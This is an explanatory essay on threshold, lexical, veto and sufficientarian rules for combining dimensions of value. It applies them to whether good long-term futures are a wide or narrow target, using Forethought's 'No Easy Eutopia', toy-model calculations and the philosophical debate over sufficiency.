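# Threshold, Sufficientarian and Lexical Models of Combining Dimensions of Value

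## What are threshold, lexical and veto models of value?

Threshold, lexical and veto models are rules for combining several judgements into one. Someone comparing two possible futures may rate each for happiness, freedom, fairness and so on, and then need a way to decide which is better overall. If they add up the ratings, enough extra happiness can make up for almost any loss of freedom, which many people find hard to accept. In a threshold model, a future's value depends on whether it has enough of each thing. A lexical model ranks one thing above another, so that no amount of the second can make up for a loss of the first. A veto model rules out a future for a single failing, whatever its other merits.

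Moral philosophers developed most of these ideas while arguing about how to distribute welfare, income and liberty. Economists later supplied axioms, and governments use simple versions to choose between projects. Applying the models to whole futures is newer. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the value of the future may behave like a product of many factors, so that one bad flaw removes most of it. If a threshold or lexical model is closer to the truth, good futures may be easier or harder to reach than the product model implies, depending largely on the exact rule.

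### One future under four rules

A dimension of value is a way in which a future can be better or worse. Three invented futures help to show how the models differ. Each has a score between 0 and 1 for happiness, freedom, fairness, knowledge and the absence of extreme suffering. Lopsided scores 0.1 for the absence of extreme suffering and 0.9 for everything else. Even scores 0.6 on all five dimensions, and Bare scores 0.5 on all five.

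An additive model takes a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅, where the weights add up to 1.

With equal weights, Lopsided gets 0.74 and Even gets 0.60, because Lopsided's other four scores more than make up for its terrible fifth score. Even scores higher only if the fifth dimension gets more than 0.375 of the total weight, nearly twice an equal share.

A product model multiplies:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₅.

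Lopsided falls to about 0.066, and Even narrowly overtakes it at 0.078. A low score on any dimension reduces how much the others contribute, but high scores on the others still help, so Lopsided stays well ahead of Bare, which scores 0.031.

A threshold model gives each dimension a minimum, tᵢ, and treats the dimension as satisfied when xᵢ ≥ tᵢ. With every minimum at 0.5, Lopsided satisfies four of the five dimensions. The strictest way to combine the five results is a conjunctive test, which a future passes only if xᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i. Lopsided fails this test, while Even and Bare pass it. If passing is all that matters, Even and Bare are equally good.

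A lexical ranking orders futures the way a dictionary orders words. It takes the dimensions in order of importance and ranks future x above future y if x scores higher on the first dimension where they differ, whatever their scores on later dimensions. It gives futures an order but no overall score, and that order depends heavily on which dimension comes first.

| | Additive | Product | All minimums at 0.5 | Lexical, happiness first | Lexical, absence of extreme suffering first |
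|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.74 | 0.066 | fail | 1st | 3rd |
| Even | 0.60 | 0.078 | pass | 2nd | 1st |
| Bare | 0.50 | 0.031 | pass | 3rd | 2nd |

The term "lexical" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) shortened the correct word, "lexicographical", because he found it too cumbersome. He wanted to put a principle of equal liberty ahead of the principle governing economic inequality. The idea is older than the name, and Rawls found it in Francis Hutcheson's moral philosophy of 1755. He allowed that such an order is probably only an approximation to the truth.

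Lexical priority in the full sense means that no amount of the second good makes up for any loss of the first. Knutsson (2016) distinguishes a strong claim, that any amount of one thing outranks any amount of another, from a weaker one, that some sufficiently large amount does. Applied to goods, these are called strong and weak superiority. On a strong view, one life rich in knowledge and friendship might be better than any number of lives with only minor pleasures. On a weak view, it might take a million such rich lives to outrank any number of the others. The same distinction applies to bads, as when someone holds that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort.

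### Telling the three apart

Writers often run thresholds, priorities and vetoes together, because many theories contain all three. They are separable, and the invented futures show how.

Start with a threshold that brings no priority. Suppose that gains above the minimum count for half as much as gains below it:

V = Σ [min(xᵢ, tᵢ) + ½ · max(xᵢ − tᵢ, 0)].

Reaching 0.5 now changes the value of further gains, but missing it can still be outweighed. Lopsided scores 2.9, Even 2.75 and Bare 2.5, so the best of the three futures is the only one that misses a minimum.

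Lexical priority needs no threshold. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual on choosing between options, explains that a decision-maker who ranks options lexicographically has to supply an order of importance among the criteria, but no outside benchmark. Without a threshold, the top criterion always takes priority. If happiness comes first and can always rise a little further, freedom only breaks ties between options with equal happiness. To avoid this problem, Rawls required the earlier principles in his order to make definite demands that a society can meet, because otherwise the later ones would never come into play. This amounts to adding a threshold to a lexical order, so that an earlier principle has absolute priority until its minimum is met and none afterwards.

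A veto differs from both because it only excludes options, leaving another rule to rank those that remain. Compare a future that scores 0.9 on the first four dimensions and 0.60 on the absence of extreme suffering with another that scores 0.5 on the first four and 0.61 on the last. A lexical ranking with suffering first prefers the second future because it scores 0.01 higher on that dimension. A veto at 0.5 excludes neither, and an additive comparison then favours the first by 0.84 to 0.52. A veto also doesn't need a scale, so "no slavery" can serve as a veto condition even though nobody has scored slavery from 0 to 1.

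Governments routinely combine vetoes with additive scoring. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, recommends scoring methods in which good performance on one criterion can compensate for poor performance on another, and mentions absolute minimums as a way to screen out options beforehand. Passing a veto on one dimension settles very little about how much weight that dimension should get afterwards. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes a case from the late 1980s, when Nirex was looking for a site for Britain's radioactive waste. Safety had been a major ground for cutting the list from 500 sites to 12. The assessors regarded the remaining sites as potentially safe, and gave the differences in safety between them a tenth of the weight they gave to the differences in cost. At a later public inquiry,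 the inspector thought safety deserved more weight.

The level of the minimum also affects which options pass, and it is easy to abuse. Lopsided passes if the minimum is 0.1, and Bare fails if it is 0.55. *Multi-criteria analysis* accepts minimums that have independent grounds, such as a recognised safety limit, but warns of bias when people choose them already knowing how the options score. The same objection applies to anyone who sets minimums for the future with a favourite future in mind.

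### Where the minimum applies

A minimum can apply to each person's life, to one dimension of value across the whole future, or to the future's overall value, however that is determined. "Everyone should have enough" sets the first kind of minimum, while the similar-sounding "the future should be free enough" sets the second.

A dimension can pass its minimum while some people fall below theirs. If nine people in ten enjoy complete freedom and the tenth has none, average freedom is 0.9, so the dimension passes but a tenth of the population does not. A dimension can also fail when every person passes. *No Easy Eutopia* mentions a future of happy and free clones. Each clone may have a good life, but the future could still fail a minimum for diversity, since diversity is a property of the population and not of any of its members. The same essay sets a line for overall value, calling a future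 "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, but this line is only a convenience for reporting. Forethought counts a rise from 45 to 55 per cent of achievable value as worth exactly as much as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so crossing the line adds no extra value, and using the label does not commit anyone to a threshold model.

Most of the literature is about persons and goes by the name of sufficientarianism, the family of views on which it matters especially that people have enough. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci 2026) begins from two questions, enough of what and how much is enough. It then grades each individual 1 or 0, and a whole distribution earns a 1 only if every individual in it does. The framework includes several dimensions within each person's life, as combinations of capabilities. Chambers and Ye's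 *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) also places the dimensions within a person's life. A person has enough on reaching a fixed minimum of every good at once, a rule derived mainly from an axiom that one good cannot stand in for another. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci are more permissive, because they allow several alternative minimum bundles, and reaching any one of them is enough. If (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) were on the list alongside 0.5 for everything, a life with Lopsided's scores would pass.

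Applying such minimums to the dimensions of a future, rather than to persons, needs its own defence. Part of the case for personal minimums is that a gain to one person does not compensate another who goes without. Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism, that it treats a society of distinct people as though it were one person balancing a single set of desires. This reason does not carry over directly to dimensions, because they are not people. If a future scores badly on knowledge but well on happiness, the people who lack knowledge may be the same people who are happy, and they may not mind. A defender of dimension minimums could answer that the minimum is a proxy for protecting people who would otherwise go without something important, or that the goods themselves do not substitute for one another, even within a single life. These answers support different minimums, and the second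 needs a separate argument for each good.

### What failing can mean

A conjunctive test yields "fail" and stops there. At least three readings of the word are possible, and they give very different advice.

On the first reading, a future that fails is worthless, so if extinction counts as zero, Lopsided is no better or worse than extinction. On the second, a failing future such as Lopsided is worse than extinction. On the third, which is much more modest, a failing future ranks below every future that passes, but it can still be good, and some failing futures can be better than others.

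The idea of a minimum does not imply the harsher readings. In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* (2014), Segall questions the value of sufficiency thresholds and uses examples in which 0 marks the point where life stops being worth living and 20 the point where it is good enough. A life at 12 is not good enough but is still well worth living. A theory of futures can use the same two thresholds, and if it sets only the upper one, it does not yet imply anything about extinction.

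### Gambles and the continuity axiom

So far, each option has led to one future for certain. Real choices only change the probabilities of different futures, and the standard way to evaluate them is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a 50% chance of a future worth 0.8 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.2 have a combined expected value of 0.5. This calculation makes sense only if the numbers measure how much better one future is than another, not just which is better.

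John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when such numbers exist. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, restate their four conditions on preferences between gambles. Completeness requires that any two gambles be comparable. Transitivity requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. By independence, mixing two gambles with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. The fourth condition is continuity. Take a good outcome A, a middling one B and a bad one C. Then there must be some probability p at which B for certain is exactly as good as a gamble giving A with probability p and C otherwise:

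if A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C for some p.

Preferences that meet all four conditions match the expected value of a single number, and only those do.

Forethought's measure of value depends on this. It sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, so a value of 0.74 means "as good as a 74 per cent chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise". Given the earlier scores for Lopsided, someone with the additive view would trade it for such a gamble only if the chance of the best future were above 74 per cent, while someone with the product view would accept any chance above about 7 per cent.

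Lexical views reject continuity, and Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* gives a case that shows the appeal of doing so. Let B be a fantastic future for society, let A be the same future with one person living one extra minute of happy life, and let C be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Continuity implies that there is some chance of catastrophe, perhaps tiny but above zero, at which a gamble between A and C is as good as keeping B. Many people feel that no such chance exists. But, as Stefánsson also notes, people cross roads to pick up a dropped £5 note, accepting a tiny risk of death for a small gain.

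A model that rejects continuity can give each outcome two numbers, the first for catastrophe and the second for everything else, and use the second only when the first numbers are equal. Suppose C is (−1, 0), B is (0, 0.6) and A is (0, 0.9). A gamble with probability p of A and otherwise C has the expected score (−(1 − p), 0.9p). For every p below 1 the first number is negative, so the gamble is worse than B. At p = 1 it is better than B, so no probability makes the two equal. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that, in general, preferences that meet the other three conditions without continuity still follow expected values, but the values are ranked lists of numbers. When preferences require a list of two or more numbers, no single number can represent them.

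An apparent way round this is a scale that Smith considers in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. One headache scores −1, two score −1½, three score −1¾ and so on towards −2, while a death scores −2. Every value is an ordinary number, yet no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But the priority holds only when outcomes are certain. On these figures, a 50 per cent chance of a death is as bad as one sure headache. Giving death a lower score reduces that probability, but never to zero. Smith's own objection is that the scale values different people's wellbeing differently, since the tenth sufferer's headache barely changes the total.

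Pass/fail thresholds can satisfy the continuity axiom. A future's value jumps when its lowest score rises from 0.49 to 0.50, but the axiom concerns probabilities, not scores. If every passing future has value 1 and every failing future has value 0, the expected value of a gamble is its chance of passing. A threshold view violates the axiom if it also ranks some passing futures above others but never accepts a lower chance of passing in exchange for a better passing future. Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, violates the axiom in this way when combined with the ordinary belief that some catastrophe-free futures are better than others.

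Forethought restricts its quantitative analysis to views that satisfy all four conditions, which excludes strict lexical views. A strict lexical view can still compare a given future with an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. But the top-ranked dimension decides that comparison unless the two options tie on it, so a future could do badly on every lower-ranked dimension and still count as mostly great.

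## Do minimum thresholds make good futures a wide or a narrow target?

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill published *No Easy Eutopia* in August 2025, as part of a series on improving the futures in which humanity survives. They compare reaching an excellent future to sailing for an uninhabited island. An expedition may arrive because the island is large or because the crew navigates well, and the essay concerns the island's size. Its sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, covers navigation and argues that if the island is small, a crew that doesn't care about reaching it probably won't get there.

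The width of the target affects what people should work on now. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that the future, if it survives, will be worth 10% of the best feasible one on average. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future ideal would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. If surviving futures are already worth 90% on average, ensuring survival adds more than improving those futures (18% compared with 8%). A threshold model would put us in this second case if most futures passed the threshold.

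### Fussy and easygoing views

Forethought calls a view fussy if, on that view, few futures are close in value to the best feasible one, and easygoing if many are. The test is to imagine the futures that might follow survival if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes for their own sake. A view is fussy if it implies that fewer than about 1% of those futures would be mostly great, meaning at least half as good as the best feasible one.

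Most people probably start out easygoing. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, in a world without war or environmental destruction and with very little animal suffering. Someone who thinks this would be good enough holds something close to a threshold model, since they want sufficient happiness and freedom and no atrocities, and don't much mind about the rest. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described a related view, on which a person needs their own part of the world to be as they want it and the rest of the future to contain nothing morally repugnant. He thought such views less tenable than they look, but "not totally doomed".

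The essay challenges the easygoing view by listing serious flaws that could persist in a rich world where nearly everyone gets what they want. Society might own digital minds as it owns software today, or it might give them the vote and so hand control to a fast-growing digital majority. If wellbeing is only pleasant experience, a future of friendship and achievement wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss, but if it also requires autonomy and growth, a future of blissful machines loses almost all the value it could have had. Many of these questions have no cautious middle option that is good on every reasonable view, and more wealth wouldn't help anyone choose.

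The essay uses the product model to explain why one such mistake would remove most of a future's value when so much else has gone right. It compares a future to a person's life. Someone with good health, work and friendships who also has severe depression is only one problem away from an exceptionally good life, yet their wellbeing may be closer to the median. Personal wealth seems to behave similarly, since people who do well on every contributing factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. These analogies don't establish that the value of a whole civilisation is a product of factors such as freedom and happiness.

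### The toy model

Forethought illustrates the effect of multiplication by giving an imaginary future N scores, each drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and multiplying them. Each score averages ½, so the expected value of the product is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 when N = 5. In that case, the future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and the one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. The product can be low even when the average score is high. One of the essay's examples has scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

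The toy model defines the best feasible future as the 99.9th percentile, whereas the essay's formal definition uses the 99.99th. With five scores, using the 99.99th percentile would raise the best feasible value from 0.48 to about 0.64. The calculations below use the 99.9th percentile except where they give both.

Uniform scores are a simplifying assumption, not a forecast. A blog post, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one that spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. It also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth roughly twenty orders of magnitude less than a near-best one. That second point needs qualifying, because the best feasible future is itself defined as a percentile, so its value also falls as factors are added. With five factors, the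 mean future is worth about 6.5% of the best feasible one, and with twenty, about 0.7%. Moorhouse also stresses in the discussion thread that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the present.

### Minimums in place of multiplication

*No Easy Eutopia* doesn't run its toy model with minimum thresholds. The calculations below are new and extend that model by changing the rule that combines the five scores.

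Averaging and multiplying serve as points of comparison. If a future's value is the average of its scores, the best feasible future is worth 0.87, and about 69% of futures reach at least half of that. If value is the product, the best feasible future is worth 0.48, and about 1.5% of futures reach at least half of that. If the best feasible future is instead defined as the 99.99th percentile, the shares fall to 62% and 0.6%. The product model is therefore fussy by the 1% test under the second definition, but not quite under the first.

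Now set the same minimum, t, on every dimension, and count a future as good only if it meets all five. A single score reaches t with probability 1 − t, and since the scores are independent,

share of futures that pass = (1 − t)⁵.

The share of futures that count as good, (1 − t)⁵, is 59% at t = 0.1, 33% at t = 0.2, 3% at t = 0.5 and 0.03% at t = 0.8. It matches the share under averaging (0.69) at t ≈ 0.07 and the share under multiplication (0.015) at t ≈ 0.57. Minimums below 0.07 therefore make good futures a wider target than averaging does, minimums above 0.57 make them a narrower target than multiplication does, and minimums between those values give a target of intermediate width. On the 99.99th-percentile definition, the crossover points are about 0.09 and 0.64.

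These comparisons treat every passing future as equal to the best feasible one. That assumption breaks down for very high minimums. Above t ≈ 0.75, fewer than one future in a thousand passes, so the 99.9th-percentile future fails and "half as good as the best feasible" no longer distinguishes between futures. The figure for t = 0.8 is therefore only a pass rate. Models in which gains above the minimum still add value need a different calculation.

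Two targets of similar size can also contain different futures. A future that scores 0.5 on all five dimensions passes a minimum of 0.5, but its product is 0.031, below the 0.24 that the product model requires. A future that scores 0.45 on freedom and 0.95 on the other four has a product of 0.37, so the product model counts it as mostly great, but it fails the minimum because of its freedom score. A person who switches from the product model to thresholds may therefore find that good futures are about as rare as before, but still have to aim for different ones.

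How much a minimum narrows the target depends on the share of futures that miss it. With uniform scores, that share equals t, so a tenth of futures miss a minimum of 0.1. With other distributions, you can infer little from t alone. "No slavery" is a strict demand, but if 95% of surviving futures would meet it, it narrows the target much less than a modest-sounding minimum for diversity that half of them would miss.

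### More dimensions, shared causes and abundance

The number of dimensions matters at least as much as the height of the minimums. At t = 0.1, 59% of futures pass with five dimensions, 12% with twenty and about three in 100,000 with a hundred. Keeping the pass rate at 59% with twenty dimensions would require lowering each minimum to about 0.026. Averaging has the opposite effect because averages of many scores bunch around 0.5. With twenty dimensions, about 99% of futures reach half the best feasible value.

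In pass/fail models, the seemingly minor choice of how finely to divide values into dimensions can change how narrow the target is. One person might list "freedom", while another lists freedom of speech, movement, conscience and association, each with its own minimum. If the scores are independent, the second person's target is narrower, even though both care about much the same things. But closely related freedoms probably rise and fall together, in which case splitting the list narrows the target less.

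The last column of the table shows the extreme case of dimensions that move together, in which all five scores are always equal.

| Rule | Five independent scores | Twenty independent scores | Five identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, at least half the best feasible | 69% | 99% | 50% |
| Product, at least half the best feasible | 1.5% | 0.2% | 13% |
| All minimums at 0.1 | 59% | 12% | 90% |
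| All minimums at 0.2 | 33% | 1% | 80% |
| All minimums at 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | 50% |
| All minimums at 0.8 | 0.03% | practically none | 20% |

When all scores are identical, minimums give a wider target than averaging for t up to 0.50, and a wider one than multiplying for t up to 0.87. With twenty independent scores, they give a wider target than multiplying only for t up to about 0.26. Scores that are only partly correlated also widen the target. If all five scores come from a single shared draw half the time and are independent otherwise, the correlation between any two is 0.5, and the pass rate at t = 0.5 rises from 3% to 27%.

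No one knows how closely the real dimensions move together, but there are reasons to doubt that they are independent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* restates the model with independent challenges, then recommends putting cooperative and thoughtful people in charge during rapid AI progress because the quality of their decisions could affect many of the challenges at once. If so, the scores share a cause. For example, a wise government might both treat digital minds well and divide the resources of space sensibly, while a tyranny might fail at both.

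Scores can also be negatively related, which makes minimums very hard to meet. If more security always means less privacy, so that the two scores add up to 1, a minimum of 0.4 on both leaves only 20% of futures, compared with 36% if the scores were independent. No future can meet a minimum above 0.5 on both.

The strongest case for the easygoing view appeals to material abundance. If wealth and technology guarantee every dimension a score of at least 0.5, with scores spread evenly from there up to 1, the share of futures that pass a minimum of 0.5 rises from 3% to 100%. On the product model, the share that is mostly great rises from 1.5% to about 14%, so most futures still fall short. Abundance raises the pass rate much more when it lifts every score past the minimum than when it doesn't. With a minimum of 0.7, the same improvement raises the pass rate only from 0.2% to 8%.

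Abundance may not improve every dimension, though. The overall pass rate can't exceed the pass rate on the hardest dimension, so if only one surviving future in ten treats digital minds acceptably, at most 10% of surviving futures pass, no matter how rich everyone becomes. The essay's list of flaws therefore matters for threshold views as well as for views that multiply the dimensions together. An easygoing threshold view needs minimums that abundance can meet, and its defenders have to justify either leaving out questions like the treatment of digital minds or setting very low minimums for them.

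### Lexical rankings in the toy model

Forethought leaves out strict lexical views, which give one dimension absolute priority over the rest, because they reject continuity, though it doesn't call them unreasonable. The toy model gives a rough idea of how wide the target is on these views. Suppose we rank options by their expected score on the top dimension and use the other dimensions only to break ties. The best feasible future then scores about 0.999 on the top dimension. If extinction scores 0, an even gamble between the two has an expected score of about 0.5, and roughly half of all futures beat it. The target is therefore wider than when we multiply the dimensions and narrower than when we average them. The figure would be the same with twenty dimensions, since the lower-ranked ones matter only in ties, which are rare.

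The 50% figure depends heavily on how extinction scores on the top dimension. An empty world has no happiness, but it arguably gets the maximum score of 1 for the absence of suffering. If it does, and that dimension comes first, every future that scores below 1 on it ranks below extinction, however well it does on other dimensions. Depending on which good comes first, a lexical view can count many futures as good or almost none.

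### Objections to bounding humanity's contribution

The second half of *No Easy Eutopia* examines how the value of a future grows with the resources it uses. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly-great future has to use most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach for something very close to the best possible purpose. Even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the feasible value. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is also far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

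To avoid such conclusions, some philosophers put an upper limit on value. A pass/fail model does this automatically, since passing is worth 1 and nothing is worth more. If common-sense utopia passes, no gamble is better than having it for certain. But Forethought argues that most bounded views are also fussy, and that the easygoing ones face serious objections. Forethought is considering smooth curves, where value levels off as good things accumulate, so its objections need checking against a model with a sudden step.

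According to the essay, a limit on the value of the whole universe doesn't widen the target. Other civilisations probably exist, and humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total. Over so small a range a curve is nearly a straight line, so value is again proportional to resources. A threshold is a step at any scale, but uncertainty makes expected value roughly proportional too. Suppose that the universe passes if it contains enough flourishing, and that nobody knows how much there is elsewhere. Humanity's contribution then matters only if it carries the total over the threshold. The chance of that is roughly proportional to the size of the contribution, so doubling the contribution roughly doubles its expected value. Conditions such as "no slavery anywhere" don't widen the target either, because some distant civilisation has quite possibly broken them already.

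So a useful minimum has to apply to our own part of the universe. The essay calls views of this kind difference-making, and objects that they violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a coin flip. The numbers show how good the world is under each option, and x is a small bonus.

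| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Options A and B both depend on a coin flip. A offers an even chance of a world worth 10 or one worth 20, and B offers an even chance of 10 or 20 + x, where x is positive. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who simply wants the world to go well should choose B. But compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Someone who dislikes risk in the difference they personally make will choose A if x is small enough.

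A pass/fail minimum makes this worse. Suppose a contribution counts as good enough at 5 or more. A passes for certain and B passes half the time, so the agent chooses A, even if x is a million. A large enough bonus may persuade an agent who is only averse to risk to choose B, but it never persuades one who applies a minimum, because all contributions of 5 or more count the same.

The problem comes from measuring the agent's contribution, not from the step. If the minimum applies to the goodness of the whole world, a dominating option by definition has at least as good a chance of passing. At worst, the pass/fail rule ranks the two options equally, as it does here with a minimum of 15 and any x. A tie-breaking rule could resolve this.

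Minimum thresholds can also lead groups to worse outcomes. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. The risky project saves either none or four, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. Two risky projects therefore save four lives with certainty, while two safe ones save the equivalent of 4 − 2x. If x is small, donors who are averse to risk in their own impact both choose the safe project. With a minimum of one life saved per donor, both choose it for any x up to 1. When x is 1, they together save the equivalent of two lives instead of four.

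A defender could change how the view compares options. The post *Better difference-making views* proposes sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before measuring differences, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with which side of the coin. In the example above, A then adds 10 and 10, B adds 10 and 10 + x, and both are certain to pass. According to the post, most of the repairs it discusses have the drawback that the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available.

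Another reply is that minimums concern what humanity owes to the people whose lives it shapes, not how good the universe is. Greaves and colleagues leave room for this, since they conclude only that the preferences they criticise are not purely benevolent, not that they are morally wrong. I think a minimum on our own conduct is more naturally understood this way. But a duty to avoid certain failures doesn't show that every future without them is nearly as good as the best.

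The essay has another complaint about easygoing bounded views, which it calls scale tipping. Some of them add up all the goods, subtract all the bads and then apply the limit to what is left. Picture a million galaxies of terrible lives offset exactly by many more galaxies of good ones. Overall this is as good as extinction, and adding a single common-sense utopia around one star makes it mostly great. Forethought finds it strange that so small a change could matter so much. (Views that apply the limit to goods and bads separately avoid the jump, but then a minute quantity of bads is enough to spoil a future.)

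A conjunctive test doesn't let goods offset bads, so this exact case can't arise, but a future's value still jumps when its lowest score reaches the minimum. Smoothing the step removes the jump without changing the size of the target. If value rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the lowest of the five scores rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a future is mostly great when its lowest score is at least 0.5. This is true of 3% of futures, the same share as before.

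Futures that miss a threshold are harder to handle. If they are all worth 0, a near miss counts the same as a hell. The model then ranks a 51% chance of passing, with a hell otherwise, above a 50% chance of passing, with a mild failure otherwise. The essay raises a similar objection to any meaningful lower limit on value. MacAskill faced the problem again with his own bounded view, which values variety and gives less and less weight to near-copies of the same experience. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) acknowledges that when enough suffering already exists, this view can imply that adding a vast amount more is worth it for the sake of one barely good life. MacAskill regards the view's handling of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it.

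Making failure worse than extinction restores a reason to avoid failure, but it can also make extinction seem better than survival. If passing is worth 1, failing −d and extinction 0, and a share p of surviving futures pass, then survival has an expected value of p − (1 − p)d. This is negative when d is greater than p/(1 − p). With five independent scores and minimums of 0.5, p is 1/32, so extinction has the higher expected value if failing is more than 1/31 as bad as passing is good. With minimums of 0.1, failing would have to be more than about 1.4 times as bad as passing is good.

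## What still matters once everyone has enough?

A pass/fail minimum stops counting once a future has met it, so a future that barely passes is as good as a splendid one. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether any minimum should work like that for people, asking whether it matters that some have far more than others when everyone has enough. Some now think a minimum can matter a great deal while other things still count above it. We can also try applying that kind of threshold to whole futures.

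### Frankfurt, Crisp and Casal

Harry Frankfurt started the debate with *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He thought concern about economic inequality was misplaced, because the trouble with being poor is having too little, not having less than someone else. Once nobody has too little, Frankfurt argued, it is "of no moral consequence" that some people are richer than others. He thought people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. In one example, ten people each need five units of a resource such as medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. All ten would die if the units were shared equally, but eight could survive if they got five units each.

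Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) bases the threshold on compassion. Crisp imagined an impartial spectator who gives priority to the worse off only when they are badly off, because compassion for people runs out once their lives go well enough. He described a choice in Beverly Hills between giving fine wine to 10 rich people and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people, where each recipient would gain two units of benefit. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can favour the 10. Crisp called this absurd and concluded that priority for the worse off disappears at such levels.

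The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A prioritarian helps the 10 rich people only if she counts a unit for a rich person more than 1,000 times as much as a unit for a super-rich one. With milder weights, she avoids the absurdity without a threshold. Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, adds that the rich and the super-rich may be equally well off in everything but money, and proposes a cleaner case in which only two people exist, at 999 and 1,000 units of advantage, and they are the two best-off people who have ever lived. Knight still sees slightly more reason to help the person at 999, especially if she is one unit behind because of racial discrimination.

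Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separated two claims that earlier writers had treated as one. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain distributive principles, such as equality or priority for the worse off, no longer apply above the threshold. Casal's criticisms of the negative thesis do not refute the positive one.

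Even the negative thesis is weaker than a pass/fail model, because it concerns how benefits are shared and is compatible with the view that more is better. Knight reads Frankfurt as allowing other goals, such as maximising total welfare, to matter once everyone has enough. Someone who thinks that a barely passing future is as good as the best one therefore needs an argument that Frankfurt and Crisp don't supply.

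### Near misses and large gaps

In the cases that follow, a person with 100 units of advantage has enough, unless the case sets another line.

Suppose enough is 100 units, and one person has 99 while another has 20. We can give the first person 1 unit or the second person 70. If the aim is to maximise the number of people who have enough, as Frankfurt suggested for times of scarcity, we should help the first. Critics call this inverted priority, because it favours a tiny benefit for someone just below the threshold over a much larger one for someone far below it.

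The usual reply is to add up how far people fall short. Helping the first person leaves a total shortfall of 80 units, and helping the second leaves 11, so the second should get the help. Crisp and Robert Huseby go further and give extra weight to benefits for those furthest below the line. This answers the objection if the units measure how well people's lives go. It may not work if they measure a resource, such as the medicine in Frankfurt's example, because a person who needs five units to survive will die with four.

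A second objection concerns people above the line. If two people could have either 200 units each or 300 and 100, everyone has enough either way, and the negative thesis gives no reason to prefer the equal split. Casal's example is a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation of delicious meals, films and spare rooms for visitors, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. That seems unfair even though nobody is deprived. Timmer (2021) reports in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* that some defenders accept such verdicts because they think inequality doesn't matter among people free from duress.

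Deveaux (2017) challenges that attitude with medical evidence in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*. The first Whitehall study, which began in 1967, followed more than 18,000 British civil servants. Men in the lowest ranks had three times the heart disease rate of men at the top, and a large difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, smoking and obesity. None of the men was poor, and the researchers blamed chronic stress and a lack of control at work.

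This is good evidence against defining the minimum by income alone. It is weaker evidence against the negative thesis, because a sufficientarian who measures health or welfare can say that a clerk whose low rank damages his heart doesn't have enough. Huseby, for instance, uses contentment as the measure and thinks people find it harder to be content when many others are much better off. None of this settles whether a gap between 300 and 100 units of welfare matters in itself when the units include the effects of stress and status.

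Any placement of the threshold seems to cause trouble, a dilemma Nielsen (2017) describes in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*. If the threshold is 20 units, where people have just met their basic needs, the view ignores the difference between the distributions (20, 1,000) and (510, 510). If it is 500, where people are contented, a mildly dissatisfied person at 499 has a deficiency, just as a starving person at 5 does. Giving extra weight to the worst off can distinguish these two people. But if everyone below the threshold has absolute priority, helping the person at 499 still takes priority over any benefit, however large, to people above 500.

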